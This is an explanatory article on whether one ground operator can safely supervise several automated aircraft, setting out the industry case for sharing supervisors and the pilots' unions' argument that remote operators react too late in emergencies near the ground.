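# Remote supervision of several automated aircraft by one ground operator, and the limits of intervening in an emergency

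## What it means to supervise aircraft from the ground

In remote supervision, software flies the aircraft while a person on the ground, the remote supervisor, monitors it and intervenes only when it needs help. The supervisor and the aircraft may be in different time zones. A data connection called the command-and-control link carries commands to the aircraft and its status back to the ground. Because the software does the flying, one supervisor can be responsible for several aircraft at once, which is called one-to-many supervision, or 1:N. When a team of supervisors shares a fleet, the arrangement is written m:N.

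Aircraft makers, delivery companies and some researchers say that one person on the ground can safely oversee several automated aircraft and step in when one of them needs help. Pilots' unions and some human-factors researchers disagree, saying that the operator cannot understand the situation and act in time when an emergency begins close to the ground. A third group says that the aircraft must handle the first moments of such an emergency alone.

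### Three jobs on the ground

The phrase "remote pilot" covers work of very different kinds, and an argument about one kind often gets applied to another.

The most familiar job is flying a single aircraft by hand from a distance. Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, give the example of the Predator, a US military drone whose operator uses a stick and rudder. According to Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a command sent through a nearby antenna takes around a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft, and the pilot then waits about as long again to see the result. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. Even delays of less than a tenth of a second can degrade continuous steering, and an aircraft that depended on constant correction could not tolerate an interruption in the link. For these reasons,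 Hobbs writes, virtually all remotely piloted aircraft need some automation on board, and their pilots become supervisors. This happens even when there is only one aircraft and nobody is trying to save on staff.

The dispute centres on the job of supervising several automated aircraft. Wing (2022), a drone delivery company, says its staff do this from offices in Palo Alto and the Dallas-Fort Worth area, without a joystick or live video. The company's software plans each route, checks the health of each drone and responds to problems in flight. The supervisors monitor the missions, the weather, other air traffic and the state of the whole system, and they answer alerts. Wing calls them "pilots in command", a much broader use of "pilot" than the traditional one.

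Another idea is for a person on the ground to assist an airliner's lone pilot. The pilot would still fly the aircraft unless they collapsed or turned out to be a threat. Hobbs points out that moving control to the ground would instantly turn the airliner into a remotely piloted aircraft full of passengers. When he wrote, in the mid-2010s, researchers had only begun to study what that would involve.

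An emergency can change one job into another while an aircraft is in the air, and this can also happen with a supervised fleet. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025), a NASA white paper, collects experts' ideas without endorsing them. One is the ability to move an aircraft from shared supervision to a dedicated pilot. In this handoff, the pilot takes over responsibility partway through the flight and has to learn what has already happened.

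### Asking first, or acting unless stopped

The aviation researcher Charles Billings described how much software may do without a person's agreement on a seven-level scale, from direct manual control to an aircraft that needs no human attention and may not allow any intervention. Two levels near the upper end matter most for supervision. In control by consent, the software works towards general goals but acts only after the person approves. In control by exception, it takes every necessary action unless the person intervenes.

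Olson and Wuennenberg illustrate both arrangements with the example of another aircraft on a converging path. Under consent, the software computes an avoiding turn and requests permission. The supervisor needs enough information and time to judge the turn, and research they cite suggests that this is hard to provide when time is short. Under exception, the aircraft turns at once and the supervisor may cancel the manoeuvre afterwards. This removes the wait for approval, but they think it may demand even more of the supervisor, who has to recognise what the aircraft is doing, work out why, and have a way to stop it while the turn is already under way.

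If the supervisor is looking at something else, an aircraft under management by consent stays on its collision course, but one under management by exception goes ahead with the manoeuvre, which is good only if the software is right.

The US Navy chose to let its Triton, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, manoeuvre to avoid other aircraft without the operator's prior approval. Marcie Langelier, who worked on the programme, explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018) that the avoidance software has to be on board and act by itself because aircraft close on each other quickly and communication and processing take time. The operator learns of the manoeuvre as soon as possible after it happens. Langelier also said some of the operator's information might be greyed out during the event. The Navy was still working out when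 a person should be able to override the software, and how control should return to the automation afterwards.

One aircraft can also mix these arrangements, so who is in control depends on the function. For example, an aircraft might report its position with no human involvement but leave collision avoidance entirely to the operator.

### What a ground station shows, and what it leaves out

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing lists what a supervisor sees. It covered flights of up to 50 small drones per pilot over sites closed to the public. The pilot's station had to display each drone's altitude, position, direction, ground speed and distance, along with the condition of its battery, navigation signal and link. It also had to give a visible or audible alert if performance degraded, the link failed, a drone crossed its geofence (a virtual boundary)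 or something intruded.

Stations for more advanced automation also show the software's planned actions. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues describe a NASA research station in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*. Its display is built around a map that shows the aircraft as an icon, with panels of data beside it. One panel is for detect-and-avoid software, which keeps an aircraft without an onboard pilot clear of other traffic. Coloured wedges around the icon can mark the directions that are unsafe to fly. Another panel shows the top three choices of a program that picks an emergency landing site from a preset list, flies the aircraft there and lands it.

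The operator mostly sends the aircraft goals, such as a new waypoint, a different altitude or speed, or an instruction to hold position, return home or land. Software turns these into movements of motors and control surfaces. Depending on the system, the operator may be able to fly one aircraft at a time by hand, or may have hardly any manual control. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality station that shows a simulated fleet as miniatures on a virtual table. Its user can edit a drone's route or fly one drone manually while the others continue automatically. The Global Hawk, a large military aircraft, gives its operators only limited manual control.

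Some aircraft also accept a command of last resort, which releases a parachute or brings the aircraft down in a controlled crash. Hobbs notes that the first Global Hawk lost came down because someone sent this command by mistake, and he recommends requiring two distinct actions to send it. Such safeguards take time, and operators in NASA's trials wanted a return-home command that took less than five seconds. Politowicz and colleagues also warn that people can come to swipe a confirmation bar out of habit, without reading what they are confirming.

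A ground station cannot easily supply the cues that a pilot on board picks up without trying. *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008) compares the two positions for several kinds of trouble. When a jet engine fails, the pilot on board will often hear a bang, feel the airframe shake and sense the nose swing sideways. The remote pilot sees a number change colour and perhaps hears an alarm. Just before a stall, when the wings are about to stop producing enough lift, the pilot on board feels the controls go soft and may feel the aircraft shudder. The remote pilot has readings of airspeed and power instead. A pilot on board could see ice on the windscreen wipers, but a remote pilot may see only an odd engine reading.

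Alarms do not always make up for the sights, sounds and smells that a remote pilot misses. Before a Predator B crashed in April 2006, its ground station sounded a warning for the failed engine, but the station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite connection had dropped. Hobbs notes that remote pilots also cannot smell an onboard fire or hear hail, and compares the view through some onboard cameras to looking through a soda straw. Shortly before one crash, the remote pilot apparently did not know that the aircraft was upside down.

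Working from the ground also has some advantages. The sense of balance misleads pilots in cloud, sometimes fatally, and Williams notes that people in a stationary control room generally escape those illusions. Hobbs thinks that a remote pilot with a well-designed traffic display will almost certainly know more about nearby aircraft than a pilot who can only look out of the window. Olson and Wuennenberg argue that a supervisor who is not steering has less use for the exact tilt of the wings than for the software's current mode and next move. Operators in the NASA trials lacked this kind of information. They were unsure what path the aircraft intended to take during an automatic avoidance manoeuvre and which emergency landing site had been chosen. The drones in those trials could not send this data to the station, so the operators' complaints show how much they want it, but not how well the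 finished display would work.

### Situation awareness

Researchers group these concerns under the term situation awareness. Xu and colleagues give the standard three levels as perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

A remote pilot's story in Hobbs's chapter illustrates perceiving, understanding and anticipating. The pilot had commanded an aircraft to level off at 5,000 feet, but its throttle was stuck. Perceiving meant noticing that the altitude reading had passed 5,000 feet and was still rising. Understanding meant realising that the aircraft really was still climbing because of a fault, and that the reading wasn't due to the usual delay in the data. Anticipating would mean seeing that the climb would continue, perhaps into the path of other traffic, unless someone dealt with the engine. The pilot realised what was happening only when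 the aircraft was 300 feet too high, and said that on board you would feel the aircraft level off.

Each level depends on the one before it, and the first can fail even when a person has little to watch. In the NASA trials, each operator had only one drone, but according to the feedback, one operator did not notice a lost link until after the flight.

### One flight, twice

In a delivery of the kind Wing describes, an order arrives and the software plans a route, checks the drone and launches it. The drone is one of several flights on the supervisor's screen. For the next few minutes, the supervisor watches the weather, the traffic and the fleet as a whole, and does nothing to this drone while it makes its delivery, returns and lands. On an uneventful day, the most hands-on part of the job may come after the landing. According to DroneDJ, a drone news site, the supervisor then checks on a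 monitor that the drone is sitting correctly on its charging pad and, if it is not, sends someone at the site to move it.

Suppose a motor starts to fail on the way out. The drone's sensors detect the loss of power, a message travels down the link, and an alert sounds. The supervisor, who may have been studying a line of storms, has to find the right drone, select it, work out what is wrong, choose a response and confirm it. The command then travels back up and takes effect. The takeover time runs from the start of the failure until the command takes effect. It has to fit inside the available time, which ends at the last moment when an action can still prevent the accident.

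A supervisor can make mistakes even when selecting which drone to control. In 2022 a NASA researcher controlled two drones at once, one real and one simulated. After the test, Politowicz and colleagues wanted a one-click switch between aircraft, no pop-up alerts during the switch, and confirmation of which aircraft would receive the next command. Without these features, a supervisor can lose seconds or send a command to the wrong drone.

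When the supervisor gets involved depends on the design. If the drone relies on its supervisor for a response, it does nothing useful until the command arrives. Under control by consent, it proposes a landing site and waits for approval, while under control by exception it may already be heading there when the alert sounds. Software that detects a failure and responds without waiting for anyone is called onboard contingency automation. The supervisor's remaining job is to catch problems the software has missed, such as people standing on the landing site. Hobbs thinks that someone may need to check for people there, though a supervisor with no live camera picture, like those at Wing, could not do it by looking. If the failure also cuts the link, the supervisor can do nothing for the moment, and the drone follows a preset plan.

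### Four classes of aircraft

The same failure means different things in different aircraft.

Small delivery drones fly below 400 feet with nobody on board, so the people at risk are those underneath and those in other low-flying aircraft. A drone that loses all lift at that height reaches the ground within seconds. These drones are the most mature part of the field, but the final US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight is not yet settled. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that it was still under federal review. NASA also uses small drones as stand-ins for larger aircraft in its experiments. These experiments reproduce the screens and tasks well enough, but nobody in them is responsible for passengers.

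Uncrewed cargo aircraft can be far larger, up to the converted airliners that Hobbs mentions as possible freighters. With no one on board, the aircraft becomes expendable in an emergency, and the pilot's task is to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. Height helps because it gives the aircraft time to glide to a safer place. When NASA sent Ikhana, a large remotely piloted aircraft, to monitor wildfires in 2007, planners identified more than 280 places where it could glide after a complete engine failure to make an emergency landing or crash. A freighter may have minutes to reach such a place from cruising altitude, but much less time just after take-off.

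Air taxis would carry a few passengers on short trips over cities. With passengers on board, deliberately crashing in an empty field is no longer an acceptable way to handle an emergency. Much of each trip would also take place near the ground, where a supervisor has little time to help.

Airliners carry far more people, but they spend most of a flight at high altitude, and the ground assistant works with at least one pilot aboard who can hear a bang or smell smoke. Findings about one person watching twenty drones therefore apply to airliners mainly when that pilot can no longer fly.

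## The case for one supervisor over several aircraft

The case for having one person supervise several aircraft starts with how little a supervisor does on a normal flight. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing an air taxi with no pilot on board. Jonathan Lovegren, its head of autonomy and airspace integration, says in Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Exec Describes Autonomy First Approach* that its supervisors will likely "not be doing much at all" when things go well. They would approve take-offs, follow the weather and perhaps talk to air traffic control. A company that assigned one supervisor to each aircraft would pay mostly for idle time.

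Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* presents having one supervisor for several aircraft as the next step in a long trend. Airliners once carried navigators and flight engineers, until computers took over their work. Wisk says computers now perform about 93% of the functions on an airliner. That figure doesn't measure how hard the other 7% are, so the case depends on which tasks the person keeps. Wisk gives the aircraft the frequent and urgent ones, such as staying clear of traffic and responding to system failures. The supervisor makes rarer and more complex decisions, such as where to send an aircraft whose landing site has closed. The supervisor can also order an immediate precautionary landing, but has no controls for flying the aircraft by hand.

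Wisk gives the same answer to the objection that a person on the ground would react too late. Lovegren says the company designed the aircraft so that its safety does not depend on anyone's reaction time, and that expecting a relaxed supervisor to intervene suddenly in an emergency would add risk. Wisk therefore agrees with those who say the aircraft must handle the first moments alone, and uses that design to justify giving each supervisor more aircraft.

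The commercial argument is that pilots are expensive and limit how fast a service can grow. In their *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), Boeing and Wisk expect remote supervision to remove "the weight and cost of flight crews". Both matter in an aircraft with only four to six passenger seats. A piloted service also needs a pilot for every aircraft in the air, so it can grow only as fast as it can hire pilots.

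Wisk hopes to recruit supervisors from a wider pool, including people who cannot meet the medical requirements for airline pilots, such as someone who uses a wheelchair. But the company has not settled what qualifications a supervisor needs, including whether the person should be a commercial pilot, an air traffic controller or both. If regulators require a full commercial licence, the pool will be much smaller than Wisk hopes, although each recruit could still cover several flights. Wisk says its supervisors would fill new jobs rather than replace airline pilots.

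Drone delivery companies such as Wing already put the same idea into practice, and they have even less money to spend on each flight. NASA's researchers are more cautious. The abstract of *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* says only that automation "may eventually" let one pilot or a small team operate many aircraft safely. According to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, NASA's Langley Research Center is working on a gradual path from one operator per aircraft (1:1) to one operator for several aircraft (1:N), and then to teams that share several aircraft (m:N) and whose members have different roles.

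### What the saving is worth

Suppose a supervisor costs $120 an hour, including benefits and training (an assumed figure, not a reported wage). If all the supervisor's aircraft are in the air, the labour cost per flight hour is $120 divided by the number of aircraft. The table also assumes a 30-minute air taxi flight with four passengers and a ten-minute drone delivery of one parcel.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Labour cost per flight hour | Cost per air taxi passenger | Cost per parcel |
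|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $60 | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| 3 | $40 | $5.00 | $6.67 |
| 10 | $12 | $1.50 | $2.00 |

Going from one aircraft per supervisor to ten saves $108 per flight hour, and $80 of that comes from the first two aircraft added. The tenth aircraft saves only $1.33. If a supervisor costs C dollars an hour and already oversees N aircraft, adding one more saves C/(N(N+1)) dollars per flight hour. A different wage would change the dollar amounts, but the first two aircraft added would still account for about three-quarters of the saving.

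An air taxi company can therefore get most of the savings from a cautious ratio, and can afford to spend some of them on safety. Keeping one relief supervisor for every two on duty would raise the cost at 1:3 from $40 to $60 per flight hour, still half the cost at 1:1. Delivery companies have more reason to raise the ratio further, because cutting the labour cost of a delivery from $6.67 to $2 could determine whether anyone will pay for it.

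Real savings would be smaller than those in the table. Aircraft spend time loading and charging, and if only two of a supervisor's three are in the air on average, the cost is $60 rather than $40. The company also still has to pay its planners and ground crew. Removing the pilot frees a seat even when each aircraft has its own supervisor, so the extra seat is not an argument for sharing supervisors.

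### How the service would run

Boeing describes air taxis flying 30 to 60 nautical miles, mostly between 1,200 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Staff in a fleet operations centre would divide the work that a pilot and an airline's dispatcher do today.

Before each flight, a fleet manager prepares a plan covering the route, expected energy use, landing pad and alternative landing sites. The pad must be reserved because a battery-powered aircraft cannot hover for long waiting for a space. The supervisor then accepts or rejects the plan. A supervisor who accepts it becomes responsible for the aircraft's safety and has the final say over changes.

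Each aircraft follows a fixed route, and software alerts the supervisor if the aircraft strays from the plan or falls behind schedule. If a storm blocks the way, the fleet manager can prepare a new plan for the supervisor to approve and send. The aircraft acts without approval when it has to avoid a collision or has lost its link. Other staff talk to the passengers, and a manager at each landing site controls the pads. If one aircraft needs a supervisor's full attention, colleagues can take over the others.

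Under Boeing's timetable, pilots stay on board until 2028, each supervisor oversees up to three aircraft from 2028 to 2032, and supervisors oversee many aircraft after that. Boeing says the ratio could be only one or two aircraft per supervisor, depending on human-factors studies and regulators. It also says that supervising several aircraft must prove at least as safe as today's piloted flights. Lovegren likewise expects Wisk to start with three aircraft per supervisor and later reach five, eight, or ten or more.

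Two cargo companies, Joby Aviation and Reliable Robotics, have instead put automation into the Cessna Caravan, an existing single-engine aeroplane that flies from ordinary runways. Reliable's subsidiary plans to carry cargo from Albuquerque to Santa Fe, New Mexico, and Durango, Colorado, with a remote pilot supervising (Ryan, 2026, *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*). A third company, Elroy Air, has built a new cargo aircraft that takes off vertically and needs no runway.

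The companies disagree about whether to start from a piloted design. Joby Aviation says in *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) that adding automation to an already certified aircraft gives it a practical way to expand. Lovegren, speaking about rival air taxis, says it is unrealistic to expect to switch off the pilot's controls later, because an aircraft without a pilot has to meet different standards and needs a new certificate. Starting with a pilot may let a company start flying sooner, but he thinks it will take longer to reach a large, profitable fleet.

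### Talking to air traffic control

In Boeing's plan, the supervisor speaks to air traffic control. The supervisor's voice travels over the command-and-control link to a radio on the aircraft, which relays it to the controller. Where air traffic control has the equipment, the two can talk over a ground network instead.

A supervisor with one aircraft talks to air traffic control much as an ordinary pilot does, but a supervisor with several may have to follow several radio frequencies and answer different controllers. Andy Lacher, the NASA researcher who compiled the white paper on multi-aircraft operations, told the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024) that it is "really hard" for one pilot to talk with multiple controllers at once.

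Lacher distinguishes the supervisor's job from that of a controller, who already handles 15 or more flights. The controller manages a single piece of airspace, while a supervisor's aircraft may be in several. The supervisor also has to judge whether each instruction is safe for that aircraft before following it, so he does not think software that simply turns a controller's speech into commands would be enough.

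The chance that several aircraft will need the supervisor at once grows quickly with the number of aircraft. Suppose each aircraft needs its supervisor on the radio for 10% of its flight, at random times. Two or more would need the supervisor at once about 3% of the time with three aircraft, and about 26% of the time with ten. In practice the calls would not come at random, since a storm or a closed runway can make several controllers call at once.

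Boeing accepts that radio instructions may limit how many aircraft one supervisor can handle. When a controller tells an aircraft to change heading or altitude, the supervisor has to enter the command, and Boeing says giving the supervisor fewer aircraft at such times may help. That would require spare supervisors on days when bad weather or heavy traffic is already keeping everyone busy.

Boeing's main solution is to reduce the need to talk. Air taxis would follow fixed routes that keep them away from other traffic, and would get clearance for the whole flight before take-off. Under agreements made in advance, controllers would step in only when something unusual happened. A synthetic voice or a recording could make some of the routine calls.

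The NASA white paper also considers going further by removing the need for air traffic control services on these flights. The idea is based on visual flight rules, under which pilots watch for other aircraft themselves and, in much of the airspace, do not rely on a controller to keep them apart. Sensors and software would give uncrewed aircraft a similar freedom. Air traffic control would approve areas near airports for such flights in advance, and the handoff to a dedicated pilot would be the fallback. According to the paper, the approach needs more research and testing.

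*Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026), by SkyGrid (a Boeing joint venture) and Wisk, proposes new flight rules for automated air taxis. It describes how the aircraft would normally behave, but leaves to later papers the emergency procedures and the question of who is accountable, which would determine what a supervisor has to do when a flight goes wrong.

Delivery drone operators have largely avoided the problem of talking to air traffic controllers. Lacher said in 2024 that the experimental multi-drone flights in the United States were mainly around Dallas, in special airspace where operators did not routinely have to deal with air traffic control. Those flights can provide evidence of how well one person watches a group of drones, but not of whether the same person could also answer several controllers.

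Wisk has tested having one person supervise several aircraft, using both pilots and non-pilots. In one round, supervisors with several aircraft had to respond to multiple route changes from air traffic control. Wisk says some changes to its displays and procedures improved performance significantly and others only moderately, but it has not released the results.

### Why NASA's group stopped looking for one number

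NASA's working group on multi-aircraft operations includes people from government, industry and universities. According to NASA, Lacher came to lead it with Andy Thurling of DroneUp, a drone delivery company. The group therefore has practical experience, but some members have a commercial interest in having each operator supervise more aircraft.

According to Unmanned Airspace's *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*, the group first tried to find the "ideal" or minimum number of people needed to oversee a given number of aircraft. Commercial UAV News reports that the group's researchers found the answer depended on how busy the airspace was, how large an area the person had to monitor and the person's tasks. Research presented at the group's 2025 meeting found that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did.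 Aptima, which runs the meetings, limits this finding to the "particular set of operations" studied.

A single ratio of aircraft to supervisors would not suit every operation. Someone who answers occasional alerts from 20 drones over one suburb may have less to do than someone who speaks to controllers for three aircraft near three different cities. A company can also raise its ratio by moving work to other people. In Boeing's plan, a supervisor can watch three aircraft partly because fleet managers prepare the routes and other staff look after the passengers. Counting those employees as well would give fewer than three aircraft per person.

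The group now asks what people in these operations need to do, and when. One subgroup studies interventions and exceptions, and another studies the design of remote crews. The group has also dropped "m:N" from its name and is now the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group. Wisk and NASA took a similar approach in their joint research. Wisk's *Removing Barriers for Safe Multi-Vehicle Operations* says they would define the operator's role and choose the scenarios to test before planning simulations.

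This makes the case for sharing supervisors more credible, but harder to state in one number. A company that wants to use 1:3 has to show that its supervisors can do their particular job with three aircraft, including talking on the radio and taking over flights from colleagues. Another company's success at 1:20 would not show this if its supervisors never speak to a controller.

### What had flown by late 2026

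Three companies demonstrated automated cargo aircraft in the United States between August and October 2026. All three are in a federal programme that lets companies fly real missions before their aircraft are certified, so that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can use the results to write rules.

For a week in late August, Elroy Air flew its uncrewed Chaparral aircraft, which can carry more than 500 pounds, from Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana with medical supplies, spare parts and water. *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* (Popa, 2026) reports that the route passed over houses and that air traffic control handled the aircraft alongside the airport's other traffic. These flights show that an uncrewed cargo aircraft can fit in with other traffic at a working airport, though the evidence covers only one aircraft over one week.

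Joby announced in September that its automated Caravan had crossed the United States, covering 3,199 miles with several stops. It taxied, took off, flew and landed by itself, and changed course to avoid thunderstorms. People supervised it from California and South Carolina, up to 2,323 miles away. A safety pilot was on board throughout, but Joby says the pilot never touched the controls. The same was true of Joby's 2025 flights in Hawaii, which operators ran from Guam, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*.

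Reliable Robotics flew its Caravan at Albuquerque International Sunport in October, with the remote pilot in Mountain View, California. The Sunport is New Mexico's largest commercial airport and handles both military and civilian traffic (Daleo, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, 2026). The FAA's announcement did not mention a safety pilot, but AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that one was on board. Reliable had flown a Caravan with nobody inside in 2023, but its first commercial product will still need a pilot in the aircraft. Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026) reports that the chief executive expects pilot-free flights to be at least three years away.

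Each company demonstrated one aircraft, and none of these accounts describes a person supervising more than one at a time. The flights therefore support the claim that software can do the routine flying, but they did not test whether one person can divide their attention among several aircraft.

They also do not show how often an aircraft would need help. Joby's crossing took about 20 hours of flying, assuming an average speed of 160 miles per hour. On their own, 20 hours without an intervention would still be consistent with an aircraft needing one about every seven hours. A supervisor could easily cope with that for one aircraft, but with ten would have to step in about every 40 minutes.

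## The case that a remote operator acts too late

Pilots' unions expect dangerous problems to leave a remote operator almost no time to study them. If every problem left enough time, stepping in every 40 minutes would be easy. The main groups making this argument are the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union in the world, and the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions across Europe.

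People who make this case argue that delays add up. An operator on the ground notices trouble later than a pilot on board would, then has to catch up on a flight they were not following closely. Their commands have to cross a data link that may be slow or down. If the aircraft has to be flown by hand, the operator is probably out of practice. An aircraft at high altitude may have time to recover despite these problems, but one near the ground can crash while the operator is still working out what went wrong.

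### Cues that stay on the aircraft

Moak (2014), then ALPA's president, told Congress that a pilot in the cockpit can "see, feel, smell, and hear" signs of trouble and begin planning a response long before the best instruments confirm it. He was talking about drones, but ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* makes the same claim for airliners. It cites a FedEx flight that was about to land at Austin, Texas, in February 2023 when the first officer saw a Southwest aircraft 1,000 to 1,500 feet down the runway and called for the captain to abandon the landing. A supervisor with no forward camera would have needed a traffic display or a controller to learn that the Southwest aircraft was there.

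Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) think distance from the aircraft may also make it harder for operators to catch their own mistakes. In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, a paper for the UN's aviation agency, they note that airline pilots make mistakes fairly often but catch most of them quickly. A pilot who sets too little power, for example, can hear the engines go quiet, while a remote supervisor may see only the number they just entered.

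Better sensors could restore some of the cues that a remote operator misses. An accelerometer can measure a shudder, and a microphone can transmit a bang. But a designer has to decide in advance which cues to send, while a pilot on board also gets the ones the designer didn't anticipate.

A crew can have the cues and still not understand them. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning sounded and the airframe shook, but French investigators concluded that the pilots never understood that they were in a stall.

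### Joining a flight halfway through

According to ECA's *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)*, a pilot on the ground will always have a limited "picture" of the flight, because that picture comes entirely from transmitted data. ECA expects such a pilot to lose potentially life-saving time building situation awareness, especially when following several aircraft.

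ALPA's *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations* (2019) accepts that one person could reasonably monitor several flights while everything is normal. But in a NASA experiment it cites, ground pilots had difficulty keeping the state of each flight separate once something went wrong. ALPA warns that they could then act on information about the wrong aircraft, and suggests that each remote pilot may be able to handle only one flight.

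That limit would remove most of the financial reason for moving pilots to the ground. ALPA estimated that flying airliners with one pilot could save US airlines about $8.3 billion a year before the cost of new equipment and ground staff. If every pilot removed from a cockpit instead supervised one flight from the ground, the airlines would save only about $700 million, mostly in travel costs. More than 90% of the saving therefore depends on having each ground operator supervise several flights, which ALPA considers unsafe.

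ALPA also said in 2019 that it had found no documentation definitively showing that one ground pilot could safely support several aircraft. The FAA has since granted Wing a waiver that allows up to 50 small drones per pilot. The waiver does not address ALPA's point about airliners, but it shows that the FAA no longer limits every pilot to one flight at a time.

### Two pilots in separate rooms

Airline pilots coordinate partly through nods, glances and the sight of a colleague's hand moving to a switch. In a 2014 NASA study that ALPA describes, ten two-pilot crews flew simulated flights that included a diversion. Each crew flew some flights side by side and others from separate rooms, talking by microphone. The separated pilots were confused far more often, mainly about what the other was doing and about the landing procedure. Most also rated their workload as higher when separated.

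Saying everything aloud also takes time. A later NASA analysis found that an airline pilot with help from the ground could have up to 24% more tasks during a diversion than the captain of a normal crew. The Allied Pilots Association's *Single Pilot Part 121 Operations* warns that this kind of remote help would slow decisions and that even a slight delay could be catastrophic in an abnormal situation.

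The 2014 study supports the narrower conclusion that separation made the work harder but not impossible, since the crews completed their required tasks in both arrangements. Airlines could also train crews to work separately, as pilots already learn to work with controllers they cannot see.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a broader argument in "Ironies of Automation", a paper mainly about people who supervise automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the jobs that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for failures and take over when one happens.

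Bainbridge thought people were badly placed both to monitor an automated process and to take it over when something goes wrong. Even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can replace some of the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use, and the operator takes control just when the process is behaving strangely and controlling it requires more skill than usual.

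The operator also lacks recent knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that people running plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator interrupted by an alarm has no such time to prepare. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

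ALPA applies the same reasoning to pilots in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024). The paper cites an FAA circular that says airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, which may leave them less ready to do it suddenly. The FAA now requires airlines to add training in manual flying. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who ditched an airliner in the Hudson River, says that flying highly automated aircraft "requires much more training and experience, not less". A remote supervisor might not fly by hand at all, and so could be even less ready to take over.

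Bainbridge's argument covers knowledge of the aircraft as well as manual skill, so it still applies to Wisk's supervisors, who will have no manual controls. They cannot lose the skill of using such controls in an emergency, but they can lose their judgement about how the aircraft behaves when it is damaged or short of power.

Assigning more aircraft to each supervisor gives the supervisor more practice with emergencies but leaves less attention for each aircraft, so it weakens one part of the objection and strengthens the other. Suppose each aircraft needs urgent help once in 1,000 flight hours, and a supervisor works 1,500 hours a year. The supervisor would handle about 1.5 urgent problems a year with one aircraft and about 15 with ten. Simulator training could provide the practice without adding aircraft.

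### Height is time

An aircraft that is already descending loses height during any delay, and the link to the operator adds to the delay. Moak (2014), in *Statement of Captain Lee Moak*, put command delays at 3 to 30 seconds, well above the roughly one second that Hobbs gives for a satellite round trip. Moak also likened a failure of the link to a pilot suddenly vanishing from the cockpit.

An aircraft that has lost its engines and is gliding down at 1,000 feet a minute has about 35 minutes before it reaches the ground from 35,000 feet, three minutes from 3,000 feet, and 18 seconds from 300 feet. If a supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand the problem, that uses about 1% of the time available from 35,000 feet and 11% from 3,000 feet. From 300 feet, the aircraft would reach the ground before the supervisor understood the problem. The time to act is also shorter than the time to the ground,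 because the aircraft has to turn towards a landing place while it can still reach one.

Height also gives a crew room to correct a mistake. They can lower the nose to recover from a stall, try to restart an engine or choose another airport. Each of these uses height that an aircraft on approach does not have.

Pilots on board can run out of time too. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In *Written Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, ALPA president Ambrosi (2026) said that the collision-avoidance equipment gave a warning about 19 seconds before impact. He was arguing for better cockpit traffic displays and was not writing about remote pilots. But if 19 seconds was too little for two pilots already in their seats, a supervisor who first has to find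 the right aircraft on a screen would have even less chance. Ambrosi wants earlier warnings, which would also help a person on the ground.

### 208 seconds over New York

The unions' favourite example is US Airways Flight 1549, which took off from LaGuardia Airport on 15 January 2009. At about 2,800 feet it flew into a flock of geese and lost thrust in both engines. The pilots saw the birds, heard them hit and felt the thrust drop.

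According to the National Transportation Safety Board's transcript of the cockpit recording, Sullenberger next switched on the ignition to help the engines restart. He then started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity when the engines cannot. About 12 seconds after the birds hit, he took over flying from his first officer, Jeff Skiles. "My aircraft," he said, and Skiles answered, "Your aircraft." Sullenberger asked for the checklist for losing both engines only after this exchange.

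Airbus had written the engine restart checklist for a failure at high altitude, and the crew didn't have time to finish it. While Skiles worked through it, Sullenberger flew, talked to controllers and considered two airports. About a minute after the bird strike, he told the controller they might end up in the Hudson, and a little over a minute later he said they would. He had to decide without rehearsing a return to an airport, which investigators later had pilots try in a simulator. He landed on the river, and all 155 people aboard survived.

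In its 2019 paper, ALPA emphasises the early start of the auxiliary power unit. This departed from the checklist but kept the aircraft's electrical power on, which ALPA calls essential to the outcome. In an account ALPA quotes in 2024, Sullenberger gives much of the credit to Skiles, who had been a captain himself and could work with him "wordlessly". They had 208 seconds and no time to discuss what had happened.

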